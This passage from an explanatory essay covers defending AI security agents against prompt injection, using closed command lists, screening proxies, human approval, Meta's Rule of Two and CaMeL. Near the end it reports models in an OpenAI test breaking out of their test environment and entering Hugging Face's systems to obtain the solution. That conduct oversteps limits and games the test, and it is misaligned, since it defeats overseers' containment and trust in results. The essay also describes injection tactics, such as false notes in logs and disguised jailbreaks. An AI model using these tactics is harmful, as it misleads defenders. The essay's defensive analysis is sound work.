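The shop's engineers would have to decide in advance which evidence each kind of alert needs. Investigating an unusual intrusion might require a record that the code doesn't fetch but that an agent free to search might have found. A false note inside a genuine log entry could also still mislead the model into making a wrong recommendation.

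Waiting for an analyst also takes time. eSecurity Planet's *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight* reports a promised incident response time of under 30 minutes for Managed Defense. That might be too late to stop the intruder in the earlier example, who reached the customer database in 15 minutes.

A stricter version lets the model extract facts and leaves the decision to a fixed rule. Shah and Kathrotia present this as a middle ground between model-based and fixed checks. Model-based checks read untrusted text, so attackers can target them with prompt injection. Fixed checks need only logging and comparison, but they can't interpret a paraphrase. In the shop, a model could record that a request claims to be part of a security test, and the schedule check described earlier could decide whether to accept the claim.

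### A closed list of commands

An agent that can write any command gives an attacker many options. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a system in which the model never writes commands:

1. Management software combines related alerts into an incident and gives the model a redacted extract of the log.
2. The model chooses from six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It also names the target.
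3. Software outside the model checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format.
4. The software inserts the target into a ready-made command, then checks the finished command for forbidden programs and suspicious characters.

If these checks work as intended, an attacker can influence the choice of action and target but can't introduce a new command. With them in place, the agent in the AIOps attack could not have added a malicious software source, because that action isn't on the list.

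An attacker can still do harm with the listed actions. A format check accepts any valid network address, including the address of the company's own DNS server, so the system also needs a never-block list like the one Ptacek and Newsham suggested. Some of the six actions are also harder to reverse than others. An administrator can unblock an address or restore a quarantined file, but may not be able to recover a deleted file. The company could let the model decide on the reversible actions and only propose the rest.

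Koutidis and colleagues tried the system on 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. In the password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In the attack with a malicious program, it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field. The researchers say the format check would have rejected this command. In the stolen-account attack, the model proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account. Those four actions were on the list, but the intruder could have logged in again from a different address.

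The system was in manual mode, so it carried out none of the 41 actions. The test shows which mistakes the model made, but it is weaker evidence that the checks would stop them in live use.

A closed list also limits what the agent can repair. Koutidis and colleagues note that installing a patch or restoring an old configuration would require a longer list or human approval. A longer list gives an attacker more actions to choose from, and an outdated one may permit actions that nobody intended.

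### What the proxy in the same study added

Koutidis and colleagues also put a proxy between the management software and the model. The proxy uses further model calls to screen the incoming log text and the model's answer. It raised the share of prompt injections detected from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The closed list did not contribute to this improvement.

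The 200 malicious test texts were jailbreak prompts taken from public collections and placed inside log entries. Fifty were disguised, for example with invisible characters or lookalike letters. A harmful request stands out in a log much more than a plausible diagnosis of a server fault does, so the 94.5% may not apply to attacks like the false repairs that fooled AIOps agents.

The proxy raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each request that passed went through three model calls. At that speed, the researchers' computer could process about 6,100 requests a day, handling them one at a time.

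Two versions that needed less computation had different weaknesses. Using a small model to select requests for the full check cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%. A fixed filter needed no model calls and caught all 50 disguised texts without blocking any ordinary lines. But the researchers had designed it to undo exactly those disguises, and it can't detect an attack written in plain text.

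When the proxy blocks a log entry, the main model never reads it. An attacker could exploit this by adding an obvious injection to an entry that the model would otherwise identify as an attack. A SOC that uses such a proxy should therefore send blocked entries to an analyst.

### Proposing without approving

An agent is limited to proposing an action only if it is unable to carry the action out, even when it concludes that it should. Instructing it to ask first is not enough, because it may not follow the instruction.

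One way to enforce human approval is with two accounts. The agent's account can read logs and add requests to a queue. A second account, which the agent can't use, carries out each request only after a person approves it. Each approval should cover one exact command and target, so that the agent can't get approval for a harmless action and then change it.

Approvals should also expire. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up. In their example, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent. The agent still relies on its old permissions, so the attacker can use account functions that should need fresh approval each time. Shah and Kathrotia recommend counting how many times the system has used each approval and storing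 the count where the agent can't alter it.

The agencies also describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may give its holder access to a system without establishing which actions the holder is authorised to take.

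Two accounts guarantee that no action happens without an approval, but the quality of the approval depends on whether the reviewer has independent evidence and time to read it. Every request also takes staff time and causes delay, so the organisation should keep this option for actions that justify both.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the company offers developers a quicker test. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

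- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

Developers can choose which property to remove. Meta suggests that an email assistant could read both the user's private inbox and messages from strangers if it sends emails only to trusted recipients or only after the user has checked them. A research agent could visit any website if its browser has no access to private data. A coding agent could change internal systems if it reads only material from trusted authors.

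A SOC agent has less choice about which property to give up, because it has to read what attackers write and security logs usually contain private data. That leaves the ability to make changes. The agent in the Ghostjacking attack had all three properties, so the rule would have required approval for it.

The rule takes little effort to apply and blocks the most damaging attacks without having to detect them. But Meta doesn't intend it to cover less severe results of prompt injection, such as false information in an agent's answer. In a SOC, false information may be all the attacker needs. A triage model that can only read logs and write summaries satisfies the rule, even if planted text makes it leave a break-in out of every summary. If the model can also close alerts, developers might disagree about whether that counts as changing something.

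Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings without reading them, and that the rule doesn't fit background processes where human approval would be disruptive. Many SOC tasks are background processes of this kind.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a stricter principle, which came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Anyone on the internet can write to the shop's web log, so a model reading the log would have only the privileges of an anonymous visitor. If the principle were applied literally, the model could not even look up the sender's other requests. A SOC could get around this by having ordinary code fetch the evidence.

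### Separating the plan from the evidence

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH, lets an agent use information from untrusted text without letting the text choose the agent's actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts. Suppose an analyst at the shop asks a CaMeL agent to check an alert and block the sender if the request was an attack:

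1. A "privileged" model writes a plan using only the analyst's request. It never reads the log.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the log and answers the questions in the plan, such as whether the request was an attack. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software applies a fixed policy. The shop's policy might allow it to block an address taken from the firewall's connection record, but never one taken from the text of a request.

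A log entry that recommends changing the DNS records has no effect because the plan contains no such step. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, and completed a similar share of ordinary tasks.

The quarantined model can still give a wrong answer. If a false note leads it to classify the request as an approved test, the software follows the plan correctly and blocks nobody. CaMeL therefore protects better against harmful actions than against missed attacks.

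It also suits some jobs better than others. An intrusion investigation is hard to plan in advance, because the analyst often decides what to look at next after reading the previous record. And the shop's engineers have to write a policy for every tool. If a policy is too strict, the agent can't do its work, and if it is too loose, an attacker may find a permitted action that does harm.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL runs its plans in a Python-like language with features that make a program's behaviour hard to analyse in advance, so developers can't get strong guarantees about where information will go. But CaMeL doesn't change the model, so companies can use it with commercial models whose internals they can't access. It can also check where data came from, which lets it catch a plausible email containing stolen data that a sandbox permitting email would let through.

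### The questions applied to a SOC

The table applies the six questions to five jobs in the shop's SOC.

| | Choosing which events to log | Running an extra detector | Closing alerts | Blocking one address for an hour | Changing DNS records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an adversary write its input? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it acts on logs |
| What authority does it hold? | Decides what later stages can see | Adds alerts | Hides alerts | Cuts off one visitor | Redirects web traffic and email |
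| Can its act be undone? | No, an unlogged event is lost | Yes, an analyst can dismiss the alert | Yes, while the log exists | Yes, it ends by itself | Yes, but stolen emails stay stolen |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably not | Not if it misses an attack | Rarely, without a sample | Perhaps, if a customer complains | Perhaps only after hours |
| Does a later check use different evidence? | No, later checks rely on the log | Yes, other detectors still run | No | Yes, a list of addresses never to block | Yes, if a person asks the site's owner |
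| What happens if it stops? | Evidence is lost | The old detectors continue | Alerts wait for analysts | Firewall rules continue | A person makes the change |
| Role for AI | No AI | AI may only add alerts | AI may propose | AI may decide | AI may propose |

The SOC should use fixed rules to choose which events to log because every later stage relies on the result. If an attacker causes a model to leave an event out of the log, neither a better model nor a careful analyst can recover it.

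A model that only proposes closing alerts could move them to the bottom of the list instead of removing them. Fixed rules could keep the most serious kinds near the top regardless of the model's output, and analysts could set aside time to review a random sample of the rest.

The SOC could let an agent decide on hour-long blocks only if it limits how many the agent can make. Attackers who find a way to trigger the blocks could then, at worst, keep a known number of visitors from reaching the shop for an hour.

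AI can also propose a retrained detector without approving it. The SOC could test each new version on a fixed set of old attacks and harmless messages, chosen before the latest data arrived. It should keep the previous version in case the new one turns out to be poisoned.

### Payments, takedowns and agent approvals

A bank can't hold every card payment until a person approves the model's proposal. But customers can dispute card payments later, and the bank may get the money back, so it can let the model decide on small payments. An instant transfer to a new recipient is harder to reverse, so the bank can use fixed limits and delays for these transfers and let the model hold a payment but not waive the delay.

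On a social network, a model can be allowed to hide posts on its own, because an author whose post is wrongly hidden is likely to notice and object. It should only propose closing an account, because a successful appeal may come too late. A person should make that decision after looking at the posts themselves and checking who made the complaints. When the model wrongly allows a post, the author has no reason to complain, so the platform also needs reports from users.

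When one AI system reviews another's actions, it should have final say over only some of them. The reviewer may decide on an edit to a file with a saved history, because a developer can reverse the edit. It may block a request to delete a production database or publish private code, or pass the request to a person, who should give the final approval. If the agent never needs internet access for its task, a fixed rule should block that access.

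### What government agencies recommend

Much of this matches the NCSC's advice. David C recommends relying more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do than on attempts to keep malicious text away from it. He adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system where the remaining security risk is unacceptable. He also suggests monitoring failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

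*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six agencies including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NCSC, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also recommends considering simpler alternatives, including eliminating a repetitive task that has little value. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that the agencies want human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, and that organisations should expand an agent's autonomy only as their security controls mature.

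Read strictly, this advice would rule out most security agents, because SOC logs are sensitive. But in July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the six agencies, said AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. It recommends approval points for riskier actions, ways to review and reverse what an agent has done, and a way to stop it. The two positions are compatible if low-risk tasks are a starting point, as the directorate describes them.

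The advice is firmer for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and power stations. Nine agencies, including CISA and the NCSC, conclude in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems. They accept other uses, such as using a model to predict from sensor data when a generator will need maintenance.

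The nine agencies also tell operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it stops or performs badly, and to set thresholds at which the system goes back to non-AI methods. Staff have to keep practising manual operation so that they remember how to run the fallback. The agencies prefer sending data out of the control network to giving the AI permanent access to that network, so that the AI doesn't become a way into the plant.

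According to Koutidis and colleagues, NIST's guide to securing operational technology, SP 800-82r3, restricts automatic containment in industrial control systems to actions that operators have vetted. A closed list of commands fits that requirement, although Koutidis and colleagues did not test theirs on industrial equipment.

### Should critical infrastructure use AI agents for defence?

After the Friendly Fire experiment, the AI Now Institute called on governments and other organisations to reconsider using AI agents for cyber defence, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, until they can fully account for the risks. It argues that the problem lies in how language models work, so neither better models nor the usual safeguards will solve it.

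AI Now advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if one of these conditions also holds:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It has access to security-critical systems.
- Its output goes into an automated process that doesn't clean its input.
- Its output informs decisions about security or safety.

This is much stricter than the Rule of Two. Meta would allow an agent to read untrusted data and run code as long as it had no access to anything sensitive. AI Now would reject that agent. It would also reject a read-only triage assistant, because an analyst uses the assistant's summaries to make security decisions. It doesn't accept human approval as a general solution either, since people under time pressure may approve whatever the agent suggests.

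Many people who run or sell security systems think that defenders can't keep up without AI agents. Vasani (2026) argues in *Rethinking data center defense for AI threats* that modern data centres need security operations centres (SOCs) built around AI agents. Jonathan Jaffe, head of information security at the insurer Lemonade, argued on Cloudflare TV that security operations centred on people can no longer keep pace. Lemonade uses "platoons" of agents for tasks such as reviewing code and patching flaws. Some products already act without approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent for Microsoft 365 and Google accounts that contains high-confidence threats by itself.

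Security vendors have a financial interest in this argument, but attackers do use AI to work faster. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that attackers build models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop tools. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with AI doing roughly 80–90% of the work.

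A test by OpenAI gives reasons both for and against handing defensive work to AI. The company tested the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with their usual safeguards off. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the solution. If attackers use such models, defenders may have very little time to respond. But a defender who gives a similar model access to a power station's network also has to consider what the model might do there.

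The two sides disagree partly because they have different losses in mind. In the earlier example, an agent saved a firm $2m a year and attackers made five attempts a year. If each success cost $500m, as it might at a power company, the agent would break even only if fewer than 0.08% of attempts succeeded. To show this with 95% confidence, testers trying as hard as real attackers would have to fail about 3,700 independent attempts in a row. None of the experiments described so far comes close to that, so AI Now has a strong case against giving agents authority over critical equipment.

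The case against using AI is weaker when the AI can't change anything. A detector that only adds alerts can't shut down a turbine, and removing it may let more attackers reach the turbine. AI Now is right that a false summary can mislead an analyst, but a power company can reduce that risk by showing the analyst the evidence before the model's conclusion.

The need for speed justifies some kinds of automation better than others. Locking a suspicious account for an hour is fast and reversible, so a model could make that decision if fixed rules limited how many accounts it could lock and exempted those needed in an emergency. An attacker's speed doesn't make it safer to let an agent rewrite firewall settings based on what it read in a log.

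### Cases the questions don't settle

The six questions measure how badly a stage could fail, not how much it helps. They suggest that a team able to read only 10% of its alerts should have AI propose closing alerts rather than close them itself, but nobody on that team has time to consider most of the proposals. Under the earlier assumptions, the team catches about 8% of attacks without AI. If a model closed enough false alarms for analysts to read everything else, the team would catch about 26%, even if every attacker used text that suppressed 68% of real attacks. Letting the model close alerts is then the better choice for this team, although it fails the six-question test.

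Sometimes acting and waiting can both cause irreversible harm. Suppose ransomware is spreading through a hospital at night, and the only way to stop it is to disconnect a server that also carries patients' monitoring data. If the AI waits for approval, the hospital may lose its records, and if the AI disconnects the server by mistake, a patient may be harmed. The hospital has to decide in advance which risk it prefers, but it would do better to avoid the choice by carrying the monitoring data on a separate server.

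It can also be hard to tell whether an act is reversible. An agent that disables one account makes a small mistake, but disabling 500 may stop a company from working, even though an administrator could restore each account. Undoing an agent's actions also may not undo their effect on the agent. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment with models that kept temporary data from a cancelled series of steps. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover data changed a later protected decision, although the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the temporary data solved the problem, but an administrator who only restored the files would not have known to do that.

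Independence between checks is also a matter of degree. The SOC can measure how often two checks are wrong about the same test attack, but it has to choose how many shared errors to accept, and a new attack may cause more of them than the test attacks did.
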